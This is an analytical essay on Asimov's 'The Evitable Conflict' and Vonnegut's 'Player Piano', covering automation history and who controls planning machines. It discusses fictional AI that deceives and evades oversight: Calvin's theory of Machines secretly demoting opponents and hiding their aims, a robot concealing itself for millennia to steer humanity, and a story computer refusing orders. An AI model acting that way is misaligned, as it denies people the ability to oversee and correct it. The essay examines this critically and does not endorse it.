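The refusal supports Calvin's theory only to the extent that a Machine with a secret plan is more likely to refuse than a Machine without one. Suppose Byerley puts the odds at 20 to 1 against the theory before hearing the reply. If a Machine with a secret plan would certainly refuse to explain, and a Machine without one would refuse half the time, the refusal brings the odds down to 10 to 1 against. These numbers are invented, but a refusal alone is weak evidence for the theory.

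A detailed answer would not have ruled out her theory either, because a Machine with something to hide could invent a plausible reason. Asimov's fiction has a precedent in a mind-reading robot that, as Clarke describes it, takes the First Law to require telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is correct.

At least three other explanations, from Ching, Ngoma and Byerley, fit the same events. If someone had kept dated copies of the Machines' instructions, an investigator should find different things in them depending on which explanation is correct.

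| Explanation | What the saved instructions would show | Where failures would occur |
|---|---|---|
| The Machines are removing opponents (Calvin) | Harmful instructions, which members followed | Among members in powerful positions |
| Members are disobeying (Byerley) | Good instructions, which members ignored | Among members, wherever they can disobey |
| The economy has become harder to plan (Ching) | Imperfect instructions to members and non-members alike | In the newest and most complicated industries |
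| People make mistakes (Ngoma) | Good instructions, which someone misread or miscalculated | Anywhere |

The canal would be a good place for an investigator to start, because an engineer can estimate without the Machine whether a slope will hold in heavy rain. If Villafranca followed his original instructions and they specified a slope that was bound to fail, then neither disobedience nor an error in his own arithmetic caused the cave-in. The investigator would still have to decide whether the Machine intended it.

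Calvin could test her claim by giving the Machine the same problem twice, naming a member of the Society as the manager the first time and a non-member the second. The two managers should have the same record of obedience, so that the ordinary correction for disobedience couldn't explain a difference in its instructions. If the member got worse instructions, that would be strong evidence for her claim. Identical instructions would be weak evidence against it, since a Machine that recognized the test would have good reason to treat the two managers alike.

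If Consolidated Cinnabar's books showed that the directors had followed the Machine, Byerley would be wrong about them. But evidence that they had ignored it would not settle the dispute, because Calvin could reply that the Machine had expected their disobedience and made use of it.

Calvin does make one prediction that could turn out to be false, which is that Byerley will be hampered at every turn if he tries to ban the Society. This is odd, because his ban would force out of their jobs the same people the Machines are supposedly demoting. Perhaps the Machines would judge a political purge more harmful than a few quiet demotions, but Calvin doesn't give a reason. Even if the ban failed, that would be weak evidence for her claim, since a legislature might reject the oath it required without any interference from a Machine. The story ends before Byerley tries.

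Calvin says the Machines keep quiet because the truth might make people unhappy and hurt their pride. Yet she tells all of it to the book's narrator, a reporter for the Interplanetary Press, which has a potential audience of three billion. Either the Machines could not prevent the interview or they did not mind it. They may have expected readers to dismiss her story as a guess, but this is another case where her theory would fit whatever happened.

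### Whether to welcome the Machines

Byerley sees that if Calvin is right, so is the Society for Humanity, and mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had any, because people were always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war, and economic and social forces they did not understand. She says the Machines understand these forces, and nobody can stop the Machines because they have absolute control of the economy. Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!", because people can avoid every conflict from now on.

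Her view has considerable merit. Unlike a drought or a depression, the Machines have to consider people's welfare. If the choice really were between the Machines and atomic war, many people would choose the Machines and consider Vrasayana's smaller salary a small sacrifice.

People had some control over their circumstances and could gain more by learning, so Calvin goes too far when she says that humanity never had any say. Ngoma boasts that his people have wiped out the tsetse fly and watered the deserts. A drought might defeat them, but it would not single out the people digging wells and move them to other jobs. If Calvin is right about the Society, the Machines will act against anyone with real power who tries to take control back from them.

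Susan Calvin seems to hold two incompatible views about what is good for humanity. She argues that the Machines must protect themselves because economic dislocation does the most harm. A few minutes later, she says that people can't know their ultimate good. She says it might be a farming society with fewer people, complete urbanization, a caste system or even anarchy, and that the Machines will take people there, preferably without telling them. If a small farming society really would be happier, the collapse of the industrial economy might be worth the harm it caused, and the Machines would have less reason to protect themselves.

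Her second view also makes it useless to judge the Machines by their results. Byerley noticed the errors because he thought he knew that a well-run economy had no shortages, surpluses or unemployment. If a caste system might be the right outcome, he could watch one develop without being able to tell whether anything had gone wrong.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, a severe critic of science fiction, reportedly praised the central theme of "The Evitable Conflict" as valuable, both empirically and as thinking about the future. According to his publisher's summary of *Phantastik und Futurologie*, the German edition of his study of the genre, Lem regarded science fiction as a store of unused opportunities. He complained that its writers at best named the problems raised by science and technology, without building them into their plots. "The Evitable Conflict" mostly avoids this fault, because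 the reader never learns whether Calvin is right and has to judge the Machines on the same thin evidence as Byerley. Its empirical value is harder to see, because so little could count against Calvin's theory.

Asimov returned to Calvin's version of the First Law in a mid-1980s novel, which adds a law that he numbered zero because it ranks above the other three. According to Social Science Space, the Zeroth Law forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, to allow humanity to come to harm. The wording is almost the same as Calvin's, but what had been her guess in 1950 about how four specialized Machines must understand an existing law was now a separate law that an individual robot could act on.

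A law about humanity as a whole is easy to take to extremes. Social Science Space mentions a parodists' robot that decides to destroy people to stop them from harming themselves any further. Asimov's own robot chooses a gentler but still drastic solution. According to *Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012), a robot that passes for human reprograms itself to serve humanity in general, and for thousands of years it hides that it is a robot because people would not accept guidance from an artifact. It faces the difficulty Calvin admitted to Byerley, that nobody can say what is good for humanity as a whole. So it works in secret to join all human beings by telepathy into a single organism, whose good would be definite enough to pursue.

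## How Player Piano removes the workers who could check

Nobody can inspect Asimov's Machines because no human understands their design. The factory machines in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) are much simpler. In Chapter I, Paul Proteus, who manages the Ilium Works in upstate New York, reflects that Thomas Edison would have recognized almost everything on the factory floor. Even the parts of the automatic controls were familiar to scientists in the 1920s. A good mechanic could check most of this equipment, but checking fails in the novel because employers no longer train or hire such people.

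### Rudy Hertz and the tape

During a war, while most workers were away fighting, Paul and two other young engineers, Ed Finnerty and Lawson Shepherd, went to a machine shop to record a machinist. The foreman pointed out his best man, Rudy Hertz, who was close to retirement. The engineers attached their equipment to the controls of Rudy's lathe, a machine that spins a metal bar against a cutting tool, and recorded him making a shaft for a small electric motor. Rudy didn't quite understand the equipment, but he was proud to be chosen, and afterward the engineers bought him a beer.

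When the novel opens, about thirteen years later, a copy of that tape is still running in Building 58. The short loop controls fifty lathes, which repeat Rudy's movements in unison. Paul thinks of the tape as the "essence" of Rudy, at least as far as the economy is concerned. With a few switches, he could make it turn out one shaft or a thousand.

The tape records what Rudy did that afternoon, but not what he would have done if the steel had been harder or the lathe older. No one can learn from it either, whereas an apprentice who stood beside Rudy could have asked him why he slowed down for a certain cut.

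In Chapter III, Paul meets Rudy again in a saloon in Homestead, the part of Ilium across the river from the Works where almost everyone lives. Rudy is toothless, rather deaf and delighted to see him. He holds out his big hands and tells Paul they are as good as ever. He puts a nickel in the player piano and points to the keys moving by themselves. "You can almost see a ghost sitting there playing his heart out," he says. He doesn't seem to realize that he is in the same position as the pianist.

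Rudy would have retired soon anyway, but nobody learned the trade after him, and that is the greater loss. If a region has 1,000 machinists, spread evenly in age from 20 to 60, and employers stop training new ones, about 25 retire each year. After thirteen years 675 are left, and after forty years there are none. Ilium is still at the earlier stage. The men around Rudy in the saloon, who are in their thirties, forties and fifties, remember the old work, though the youngsters in the booths don't. If the managers wanted the skill back, they could still find people to teach it, but probably not for much longer.

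### A wall of meters and a red light

Most of the remaining supervision takes place in the office of Paul's secretary, Katharine Finch. Meters cover three walls from baseboard to ceiling, and each shows the condition of one group of machines. In Building 58, electric eyes examine every weld and signal the result to a meter. A red light comes on when a group turns out too many rejects, and a buzzer sounds if the group breaks down completely.

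In Chapter I, the red light for Rudy's lathes comes on again. Shepherd, who is responsible for the building, is out sick, so Paul goes to look. He unlocks the control box and finds the tape and its pickups in good order. The problem is the lathes, which are losing their accuracy. They were designed for human operators, and engineers converted them clumsily during the war. Paul has long asked for permission to scrap them, with little success. He leaves them running, tells Katharine not to worry about the light, and expects the buzzer to go off any day.

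The outcome check has worked here, since the meter detected the bad shafts and Paul knows the cause. But he has no machinists to keep fifty worn lathes running, and he can't replace the lathes on his own authority. He doesn't decide what the Works makes either. Headquarters sends him production orders based on the calculations of EPICAC, the national planning computer, and he relays them to Shepherd, who sets the controls. The meters can detect a defective refrigerator back, but they don't measure whether the country has too many refrigerators.

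Vonnegut acknowledges that automation improved the goods. Paul guesses that even these lathes waste only a tenth as much as they did under human control. He remembers that the reject rate used to rise from about December 5 until Christmas and not come down until the middle of January, because workers' hangovers, quarrels and holidays affected the products. A factory that dismisses its machinists therefore gets better shafts right away, and their absence may not matter until something goes wrong that the remaining staff can't fix.

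The engineers are losing skill too. In his foreword, Vonnegut writes that in 1952 people's lives and freedom depend largely on the skill, imagination and courage of managers and engineers. Chapter V suggests how that skill might decline. Fred Berringer, a dull young engineer from a prominent family, challenges Paul to play checkers against a machine called Checker Charley. Berringer's father built the machine, and Paul suspects that the son understands little beyond its switches.

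Paul tries to concede before the first move because, he says, the machine can't make a mistake. Finnerty looks into the back of the cabinet and bets on Paul. When Paul starts taking pieces, he trusts the machine's reputation so much that he assumes its blunders are part of a grand strategy he can't yet see. In fact the machine has a loose connection, and it soon catches fire. Finnerty wins his bet because he inspected the machine. The division's chief engineer also looked inside the cabinet, but he only admired what he saw.

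### Record-playback at General Electric

Vonnegut had a real precedent for Rudy's tape. From 1947 he worked in public relations for General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, where engineers were developing record-playback, a method that records a skilled worker's movements and replays them to drive a machine tool. Noble (2011) explains the method in *Forces of Production*, his history of automatic machine tools.

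GE's engineers put a motor on each moving part of the machine tool, such as the slide that carries the cutter, and geared a small generator called a selsyn to the motor. As the slide moved, the selsyn turned and shifted the phase of an alternating voltage, meaning the point it had reached in its cycle. Each 0.075 inch of movement turned the selsyn once and shifted the phase by 360 degrees. The system was accurate to about a thousandth of an inch, which corresponds to a shift of 4.8 degrees.

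While someone operated the tool by hand, a magnetic tape recorded the phase of the selsyn signal for each direction of movement on a separate track, alongside a reference signal that kept the tracks in step. During playback, a circuit compared the recorded phase with the selsyn's current phase. The difference measured how far the slide was from its recorded position, and the motor moved the slide until the difference was close to zero.

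This comparison checks the slide's position but not the shaft's thickness. If the cutting tool wears down by two thousandths of an inch, the slide still goes where the tape directs it and the circuit detects no error, but each shaft comes out four thousandths of an inch too thick. A machinist would measure the shaft and move the tool in. According to Noble, most developers of automatic machine tools underestimated how often wear, temperature and differences in the metal would require someone to step in. The fifty lathes in Building 58 have much the same trouble, so a tape in perfect condition doesn't help them.

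GE demonstrated record-playback in 1947, a year after a bitter strike had closed its plants across the country. Although the company employed some of the best machinists in the world, its engineers did the machining for the recordings themselves and did not tell the union about the project. There was therefore no real Rudy Hertz at these demonstrations, but GE's people did hope to need fewer men like him. One manager described the system as a multiplier for the few outstanding machinists, and Vonnegut recalled that it would save the time needed to train a new generation.

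In 1977 Vonnegut wrote to Noble about the first fully automated machine tool he had seen, which cut rotor blades for gas turbines. The men who showed it to him seemed sheepish. They wanted no publicity, because the union would warn its members that they might lose their jobs. Some of the older men talked frankly about the unhappiness automation would cause, and Vonnegut said their unease inspired the novel. He was recalling events from more than 25 years earlier, and he described a milling machine, while GE demonstrated record-playback on a lathe. Lowell Holmes, an engineer who helped develop record-playback, read the book and thought it was nonsense.

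### Why industry chose numerical control

Record-playback never caught on for machine tools. Industry chose numerical control, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed with Air Force money. A programmer works from a drawing of the part and writes out every movement as numbers, which go onto a tape that controls the machine. No machinist has to make the part first. Noble compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from cards punched according to a diagram. He compares record-playback to the later player pianos, whose makers recorded a pianist's performance.

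Numerical control had real technical advantages. Record-playback could reproduce only what a person could do by hand, and the Air Force wanted parts that required a cutter to move in five directions at once. ASME's *VAULT // 1958* (1958), an article from the magazine of the mechanical engineers' society, explains that supersonic aircraft had to be both strong and light, so their makers wanted to mill whole sections from solid metal instead of riveting pieces together. GE's record-playback system also introduced small errors in both recording and playback. Visitors to the demonstrations worried that its roughly 200 vacuum tubes were too complicated for a factory.

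Noble argues that these reasons don't explain why the whole industry made the same choice. By his estimate, human machinists could do more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs, so most shops didn't need five-direction cutting. Numerical control was also expensive. In the 1950s its most ambitious programming system required the largest computers available, and only professional mathematicians had programmed it.

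He concludes that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions away from the shop floor. Several of the people he interviewed told him so. Earl Troup of GE said that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", who could set its speed and therefore its output. Another GE engineer recalled that Bethlehem Steel, whose operators were limiting production to perhaps eight finished rolls a day, had asked for an automatic machine that would let managers set the number.

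A British study supports part of this argument. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, found six record-playback machines in use in Britain. Where machinists still programmed the equipment by hand, with record-playback or similar methods, they kept control of the work and their old rates of pay. Christenson doubted that this would last, because most firms wanted to move decisions about the work to the planning department.

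Noble's interviews show that some managers valued control, but it is harder to tell how much this affected the outcome. GE stopped paying for record-playback before its engineers had fixed the flaws that visitors complained about, so nobody knows how a finished version would have sold. The company also dealt only with machine-tool makers, and many of the small shops that might have wanted the system never heard of it. EBSCO's reference article mentions both motives for numerical control, automating general-purpose machines and giving managers more control.

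In an exchange of letters about Noble's book, B. Kuttner and James Fallows dispute his account of what happened afterward. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company, writes that large, bureaucratic installations accounted for less than a tenth of the numerically controlled machines in use, and that most were in small job shops, where they often made the work more flexible. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admires its history but doubts that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skills. If Kuttner is right, many machinists probably learned to program the new machines and could still tell when one was making a bad cut.

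Noble also criticizes the novel for blurring the difference between record-playback and more complete forms of automation. With record-playback, each new or changed part would have needed a new recording by someone who could make it well. Vonnegut's managers can do without Rudy because Building 58 has been making the same shaft for years. A factory that changed its products every few months would have kept needing machinists like him. Record-playback, unlike more complete automation, might therefore have kept machinists in work, and some managers disliked it for that reason.

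### How the personnel machines sort people

In *Player Piano*, displaced workers can't easily return to industry, because personnel machines control who gets a job. Each person has a card whose holes and notches record test scores, degrees and qualifications. The machines compare the card with the code for a job and reject it if the two don't match. They also check the cards of current workers for misfits. EPICAC XIV determines how many people of each kind the country needs and what scores they must have.

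In Chapter III a man in the saloon tells Paul about his son, who has failed the national classification tests, in which 600 young people competed for 27 college places. The man says the boy can take apart a machine he has never seen and put it back together in ten minutes. Paul answers that nobody can work in the plant without a graduate degree. A man who can't do any job better than a machine, and has no other income, must choose between the Army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, whose members fill potholes and call themselves the Reeks and Wrecks. Paul suggests a repair shop, but everyone in Homestead who is good with his hands has had the same idea.

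The test has the same flaw as the bank's loan program. The Works never finds out how the other 573 candidates would have performed, so its records won't show whether any of them would have made excellent engineers.

Paul sees some of the missing evidence in Chapter VIII, when his car breaks down near a crew of Reeks and Wrecks. One of them, a former millwright who installed and maintained machinery at the plant for eight years, recognizes the fault from the sound of the engine. He cuts a new gasket from the leather sweatband of his hat, and the car runs. Paul gives him five dollars, the first money the man has earned in five years. The man is the kind of worker who might have kept the old lathes running, but Paul pretends to be a grocer and drives on to work.

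The machines' decisions depend entirely on the cards. In Chapter VII, a soldier named Hacketts thinks about a man who altered his own card with an ice pick so that the machines would promote him. The altered card instead got him confined to barracks for having had gonorrhea 26 times, then transferred to the band as a trombone player, though he couldn't whistle a simple tune. Fred Berringer was barely acceptable to the personnel machines, and ordinarily nobody would have hired him, but a senior manager knew his family and took him on anyway. People can still override the system, then, but they did so for Berringer and not for the millwright.

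### Bud Calhoun and Ewing Halyard

Bud Calhoun manages the petroleum terminal at Ilium, the fourth-best-paid job in the city, and invents gadgets in his spare time. In Chapter VIII he tells Paul that a device he designed runs the terminal better than he did and has put him and 71 others with the same job out of work. The personnel machines no longer accept anyone for the job, coded P-128, because it isn't work for a person now. Bud would take a lower-grade job, but those are full.

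Paul thinks Bud should be a designer. Bud has invented instruments for the pipeline, a car that opens its door on command, and the device that replaced him. In Chapter I, he sketched an alarm for detecting mice in the time Paul took to walk through Building 58. But an aptitude test found he had no talent for design, and the result is on his card. He has asked his university to check the grade and keeps getting the same reply. Paul suggests the grading machine may have needed new tubes, though he doesn't really expect the suggestion to help.

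Checking outcomes would settle Bud's case quickly, since anyone can see that his inventions work. Paul sees it, but he has no say over hiring, and the machines can't take his opinion into account. By Chapter XIV, Bud is going to be a project supervisor for the Reeks and Wrecks.

A barber in the novel tells a similar story. According to LitCharts' *Player Piano*, a study guide, the barber in his story hoped that nobody would invent a machine to replace him, and then invented one himself. Both men enjoy solving problems, but neither gets to decide what happens to people once the solution exists.

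While this barber talks, Ewing Halyard, a State Department official who shows foreign dignitaries around the country, reads a letter from his employer. The Department has discovered that he never completed the physical education requirement for his bachelor's degree at Cornell. His master's degree and doctorate depended on that degree, so they are invalid too. To keep his position, he must pass Cornell's fitness test.

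No one had complained about Halyard's work, and in Chapter XI he was making his thirty-seventh official visit to EPICAC's caverns. The Department could have judged him on that experience, but it relied on his records. The records were wrong about his degree, and correcting them made the decision worse. Halyard had accepted the system while it favored him. He told a visiting ruler that the government gave work to anyone who couldn't compete with a machine, as though this could happen only to other people.

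### Muscle, routine and thinking

In Chapter I, Katharine compliments Paul on a speech she has typed for him, in which he explains how this happened by dividing the history of industry into stages. The First Industrial Revolution devalued muscle work, because engines could lift and pull more cheaply than people, and the Second devalued routine mental work. Paul admits that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had said this in the 1940s.

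Katharine asks whether there will be a third industrial revolution. Paul answers that it may have been going on for some time, if she means machines that devalue human thinking, and that big computers such as EPICAC already do this in specialized fields.

The shift from automating muscle work to automating routine work matters most for checking. A steam engine replaced the worker's arms but still needed someone to watch it. Katharine thinks it ridiculous that people once stood in one place all day "just using their senses, then a reflex", over and over. But a machinist who used his senses all day also noticed when a cut sounded wrong. When factories automated his routine, they also removed this check, which nobody had listed as a separate job.

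At the dinner in Chapter V, Paul looks for a way to measure how much boredom the Second Industrial Revolution has spared people. His superior Kroner says that one horsepower equals the work of about 22 men, but no such unit exists for drudgery. Another guest suggests counting rejects, which would measure the benefit to the factory rather than to the worker. Finnerty replies that drug addiction, alcoholism and suicide have risen along with the number of vacuum tubes. Paul points out that this is weak evidence, because two things can rise together without one causing the other, but nobody at the table proposes a better way to find out how the people across the river are doing.

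### The jobs that came after 1952

The obvious objection to Vonnegut's forecast is that it was wrong for at least twenty years. American factories employed more people in 1972 than in 1952, and the typical family's income rose by more than half after inflation. Millions of people with average skills and no college degree found steady, well-paid work. In 1966, when unemployment was below 4 percent, a national commission quoted by Noble called numerical control probably the most significant development in manufacturing since the moving assembly line.

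Part of the explanation is that the machines could do less than Vonnegut imagined, and part is the economy he invented. In the novel, industries coordinate production through national councils to avoid the waste of competition, EPICAC sets how many refrigerators the country will have, and the Ilium Works may employ only one lubrication engineer. If refrigerators become cheaper to make, no rival company can expand and hire the people the Works dismissed. Real companies could, and many did. They could also hire a clever mechanic who tested badly. Much of the unemployment in the novel therefore comes from the rules about production and hiring rather than from the tape.

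The objection is weaker against the idea that people might lose the ability to check. A machinist who leaves his lathe to sell insurance may earn more, but after ten years he will probably be less able to tell why the shafts are coming out too thick. Full employment doesn't preserve any particular skill, but it makes the loss less dangerous, because workers whom employers need can bargain, strike or quit, and managers have to listen to them. Rudy's neighbors in Homestead can do none of this, because nobody across the river depends on their work.

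The postwar record is also better evidence about machines that did routine work than about machines that think. People who left factories after 1952 could move into offices, schools and laboratories to do work that no machine of the time could do. In Paul's third revolution, machines would take over those jobs too, along with the job of checking the machines. Katharine works out the sequence, from muscle work to routine work to "the real brainwork", and hopes she won't be around to see the last step.

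## Who decides in Player Piano, and why the revolt fails

Paul Proteus gives EPICAC as his example of a big computer that already does some of people's thinking. In Chapter XI of Vonnegut's novel, Ewing Halyard of the State Department shows the current version, EPICAC XIV, to the Shah of Bratpuhr, a foreign ruler. The machine fills 31 chambers of Carlsbad Caverns. It decides how many refrigerators, door knobs and pinochle decks Americans and their customers can have, and at what price. It will also decide how many engineers, managers, researchers and civil servants the country needs, and what IQ separates "the useful men from the useless ones". The number of soldiers and road menders, and their pay, also depend on its calculations.

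EPICAC acquired these powers gradually. Generals used to assure Congress that they had made their recommendations "all things considered", and EPICAC I came closer to making that true. It could compare high explosives with atomic bombs while allowing for the supply of each, the spacing of enemy foxholes, the likely loss of planes, and the number of cigarettes an air force needs to keep up its morale. This convinced officials that it should plan the coming war instead of them, though it had no wartime record. Engineers kept enlarging the machine during the war and afterward, until the original was only a minor part of it.

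People still give EPICAC its facts, and presumably someone gave it a goal. The goal was obvious during the war, but in peacetime someone has to choose it, and Vonnegut never identifies who does. In the linear programs real Air Force planners were solving in 1952, people supplied the goal as a list of numbers. A similar list for EPICAC would have to include the value of a refrigerator relative to a machinist's job. If nobody put a value on the job, it would enter the plan only as a cost.

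### The President and the engineers

Halyard has brought the Shah to a ceremony at which President Jonathan Lynn will dedicate EPICAC XIV. The machine is already running when Lynn arrives, so its operation doesn't depend on his approval. Lynn never finished high school and came to the White House straight from a television program. He reads a speech that someone else wrote and, to Halyard's disgust, reads "order out of chaos" as "order out of koze". Halyard, who earns a third as much, wonders what the President does. He realizes that politics and government now "touched almost nowhere", since EPICAC and a national industrial board do the planning and personnel machines choose civil servants for every government job of any consequence.

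Citizens can still vote, but they can no longer override the machines by voting. If they replaced President Lynn, his successor would read the next speech. This doesn't trouble Halyard, who is horrified that any American boy could once grow up to be President and then had to run the country. Lynn gives little reason to disagree with him, but voters may have chosen Lynn partly because the office had stopped mattering.

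Readers disagree about who took over from the politicians. The publisher of Vonnegut's novel describes a world dominated by a supercomputer. Granville Hicks, in a 1952 *New York Times* review reprinted by Book Marks, saw a tiny oligarchy of engineers. He compared the book to Jack London's *The Iron Heel*, where the oligarchs are capitalists. *"Player Piano" (Revisited) in the Age of AI*, a 2023 essay from the think tank AEI, also describes engineers as royalty who direct the economy.

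The engineers have rank and pay, but most of them decide very little. Paul manages the Ilium Works without choosing its products or its staff. In Chapter XII he tells his superior, Kroner, about the misery across the river. Kroner replies that Paul's job is management and engineering, and that history has already shown whether progress is good. Baer, the division's chief engineer, seems never to have considered whether it is. He gives the question honest thought, admits he doesn't know, and says he just does his job. Both men are senior enough to object to a plan, but neither thinks objecting is part of his work.

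Francis Gelhorne, the national director of industry, comes closest to holding real power. He made his fortune in taxidermy, trucking, ice cream and factory cafeterias, and his only degrees are honorary. When Paul was young, Gelhorne told him never to let anyone bluff him, because in six weeks anyone can learn 90 percent of what a specialist knows. Someone who believes that might well question EPICAC. But the personnel machines would now reject anyone with Gelhorne's background, so his successors will be people who did well on the system's tests.

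Gelhorne can still get his way in small matters. He is apparently the only person in the country who can stomach a drink called Orange-O. Vending machines everywhere offer it in his honor, though collectors never find any money in them.

A scene at the gate of the Works in Chapter VIII shows how smaller decisions pass to machines. Paul breaks a rule by letting his friend Ed Finnerty in without an escort. Bud Calhoun, the inventor, calculates that admitting Finnerty took three people six minutes each. He proposes a box on which the guard would press one button for the type of visitor and another for the purpose of the visit. A red or green light would then show whether to let the visitor in. "Policy isn't thinkin', it's a reflex," he says. Paul's secretary, Katharine Finch, protests that she makes special decisions no machine could make.

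Bud is right about the job as headquarters has defined it, since the directive allows no exceptions, but Paul has just made one. If employees stop making exceptions, they have already given up the decision, and a machine can replace them without changing any result. Paul points out that they could pin the policy to the guardhouse wall instead, which would save time and leave a person at the gate who could still make exceptions.

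### The Shah's questions

At the ceremony, Lynn says that the wisest man who ever lived was to EPICAC as a worm is to that man. The Shah takes this seriously and kneels before a bank of glowing tubes to recite a riddle about silver bells, maidens, sinking lakes and tigers' teeth. His people believe that an all-wise god will one day answer the riddle and end all suffering. EPICAC only hums, and the Shah calls it a false god.

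The Shah's riddle is not a fair test of intelligence, because EPICAC can't hear. Lynn explains that an operator has to punch in each question, then checks this with the chief engineer. Even with an operator, someone would have to turn the riddle into quantities and decide what counts as an answer. Still, the Shah is the only guest who asks for evidence that EPICAC is as wise as Lynn claims.

The Shah's last question is harder to dismiss. In Chapter XXXIII, Halyard offers him American engineers to modernize his country, but the Shah first wants someone to ask EPICAC "what people are for". An operator could enter the question, but EPICAC deals with people as numbers of workers with certain skills, scores and rates of pay. At most, it could calculate what each kind of person is useful for under the present plan. Before the calculation begins, someone has to decide whether the plan exists for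 the people. Nobody asks EPICAC the question, because a revolt breaks out around the Shah's car.

The Shah also compares what Halyard tells him with what he sees. When Halyard calls the road crews citizens, the Shah keeps translating the word as *Takaru*, or slaves. He may only be using the categories he knows, since his own country has just an elite and *Takaru*. Halyard answers that the men have free speech and the vote. This describes their legal rights accurately, but it doesn't tell the Shah how much say they have over their work.

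### A computer with no will of its own

EPICAC XIV never does anything in *Player Piano* that suggests a wish or a hidden aim, although Lynn calls it the greatest individual in history and Vonnegut describes each enlargement as the birth of a new individual. Asimov's Susan Calvin, by contrast, suspects the Machines of secretly demoting their opponents in the Society for Humanity.

Vonnegut had already written about a computer with wishes in his 1950 short story "EPICAC", which Goldstein (2022) summarizes in *EPICAC by Kurt Vonnegut*. A mathematician jokingly asks a military computer for advice about Pat, the woman he loves. The computer writes her a poem, then refuses to do anything else until he answers its questions about her. After Pat agrees to marry the mathematician, the computer destroys itself, leaving enough poems for 500 wedding anniversaries and a note saying that it wants to be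 human and think about love, not war.

That computer could refuse an order, and its owners would have learned something by asking why. Questioning the novel's EPICAC would reveal nothing comparable. If an official asked it why the country no longer needs Bud and 71 other petroleum-terminal managers, it could truthfully answer that Bud's device does the job better, which Bud already knows. He received $500 for the device, the year's largest award for a suggestion, or about $7 for each job it eliminated. Even if inspection and explanation both worked perfectly, the 72 men would still be out of work.

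People could also switch EPICAC off. An Army major guards it, but it has no defenses of its own. Its authority rests on the belief that it is "dead right about everything", as Halyard tells visitors as part of his job.

### Whether anyone tests EPICAC

Customers do get to judge one machine in the novel by its results. As young engineers, Paul, Finnerty and Lawson Shepherd designed an automatic saloon with germicidal lamps, soft recorded music, and seats that an anthropologist had fitted to the average man. On the first day, people lined up for blocks. Within a week, the saloon had about five customers on a busy day, while a dirty Victorian bar with a probably dishonest bartender opened almost next door and flourished. Because people could drink somewhere else, the saloon's owner could see that the design had failed.

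EPICAC has no competitor, and it sets prices as well as quantities. Suppose it orders a million refrigerators and families will buy only 800,000 at the planned price. It can lower the price until they buy the rest. Sales will then match the plan even if people would have preferred fewer refrigerators and more jobs.

National book clubs survey people about what they want before printing anything. In Chapter XXIV, Halyard and the Shah meet a woman whose husband has written a novel against machines. A council rejected it because it was 27 pages too long, scored 26.3 on a readability scale where 17 is the limit, and had the wrong theme. When Halyard mentions that Gutenberg printed Bibles, the Shah asks whether he made a survey first. Because the husband's novel was rejected, its objections to the system will never reach readers, and the clubs will never learn whether they would have liked it.

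The managers discuss results once a year, in a play at their island retreat. As AEI describes it, John Averageman used to earn $145 a week as a machinist and now gets $30 as a road mender. The Radical says the standard of living has fallen by 80 percent, which roughly matches the drop in John's pay. The Young Engineer replies that John now owns a large television and a laundry console, which only the rich used to have.

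Both arguments have some force, and economists would want to know what John's $30 buys. But the play is for an audience of managers, and the Radical always loses. Neither side asks whether John would take his old job back. Paul thinks the managers are like a navigator who has "erased all the reefs from his maps" to free his mind of worries.

Officials test a lie detector much more carefully than anyone in the novel tests EPICAC, although far more depends on EPICAC. When Paul stands trial for treason, the court engineer tests the detector's tubes and circuits in less than two minutes. The judge then has Paul state a lie, a truth and a half-truth, and the needle points correctly each time. Checking both the parts and the results is sensible, but it shows only that the needle follows Paul's beliefs. For his lie, Paul says that every new piece of scientific knowledge is good for humanity. The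 needle swings toward F because he doesn't believe the statement, whether or not it is false.

### The Ghost Shirt Society's letter

James Lasher, a minister, and Finnerty, who has quit a high government post, start the revolt. Their Ghost Shirt Society takes its name from the Ghost Dance, a Native American religious movement of about 1890, some of whose followers wore shirts they believed would stop bullets. Lasher argues that machines are doing to most Americans what white settlers did to the Indians, by making everything they took pride in irrelevant. He thinks people can now only become second-rate machines or wards of the machines.

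The Society wants Paul as its leader because of his name, since his father was the first national director of industry. Its members drug him, question him, and tell him they will kill him if he leaves. While he sleeps, they sign his name to an open letter and mail it to the country's senior officials, managers and engineers. This gives Paul much the same role as President Lynn, who also presents other people's words as his own, although Paul comes to believe the words written for him.

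Ludwig von Neumann, a professor of political science, reads the letter to the group. Its central complaint is lawlessness, in that machines and new forms of organization replace people whenever doing so is cheaper, regardless of what those people want or how it affects their lives. The writers accept that Americans survived three wars because of machines and managers, but argue that the methods that win wars do not give people good lives in peacetime.

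The Ghost Shirt Society proposes that people go back to work as controllers of machines, and that machines have less control over people. It also proposes that the country consider how each change in technology will affect people's lives before deciding whether to introduce it. If other means fail, the Society will use force.

The second proposal is better because it adds an override at the point where one is easiest to use. Under it, someone could have compared the savings from Bud's device with the loss of 72 jobs before the device went into service. But the letter doesn't specify who would decide, or how. When the prosecutor asks Paul at the trial which machines he wanted to destroy, Paul can only reply, "That would have to be worked out."

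The letter's weaker, religious argument is that there must be virtue in inefficiency, because man is inefficient and God created man. Man is also cruel, so the same reasoning would imply that there is virtue in cruelty.

Kroner says the letter sounded wonderful until he tried to make sense of it. The government classifies it as top secret and doesn't reply. But it persuades Baer, who hadn't known whether progress was bad, and after reading it he empties his desk and walks out. Paul suspects that a quicker thinker than Kroner could have talked Baer out of quitting.

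At the trial, the prosecutor uses the lie detector to show that Paul is rebelling partly out of hatred for his father. Paul concedes this, but answers that people who don't hate their fathers believe the same arguments, and that his hatred only makes him want to act on them.

### The uprising

Rebels from the city's social lodges, some of them dressed as Scotsmen or Indians, break into the courthouse and carry Paul away. Across the country, they take only Ilium, Oakland and Salt Lake City, and the government soon recovers the last two. The rebels also fail to destroy EPICAC, which von Neumann says was worth three Pittsburghs. Lodge members from Roswell, New Mexico, were supposed to blow it up with nitroglycerin in Coke bottles.

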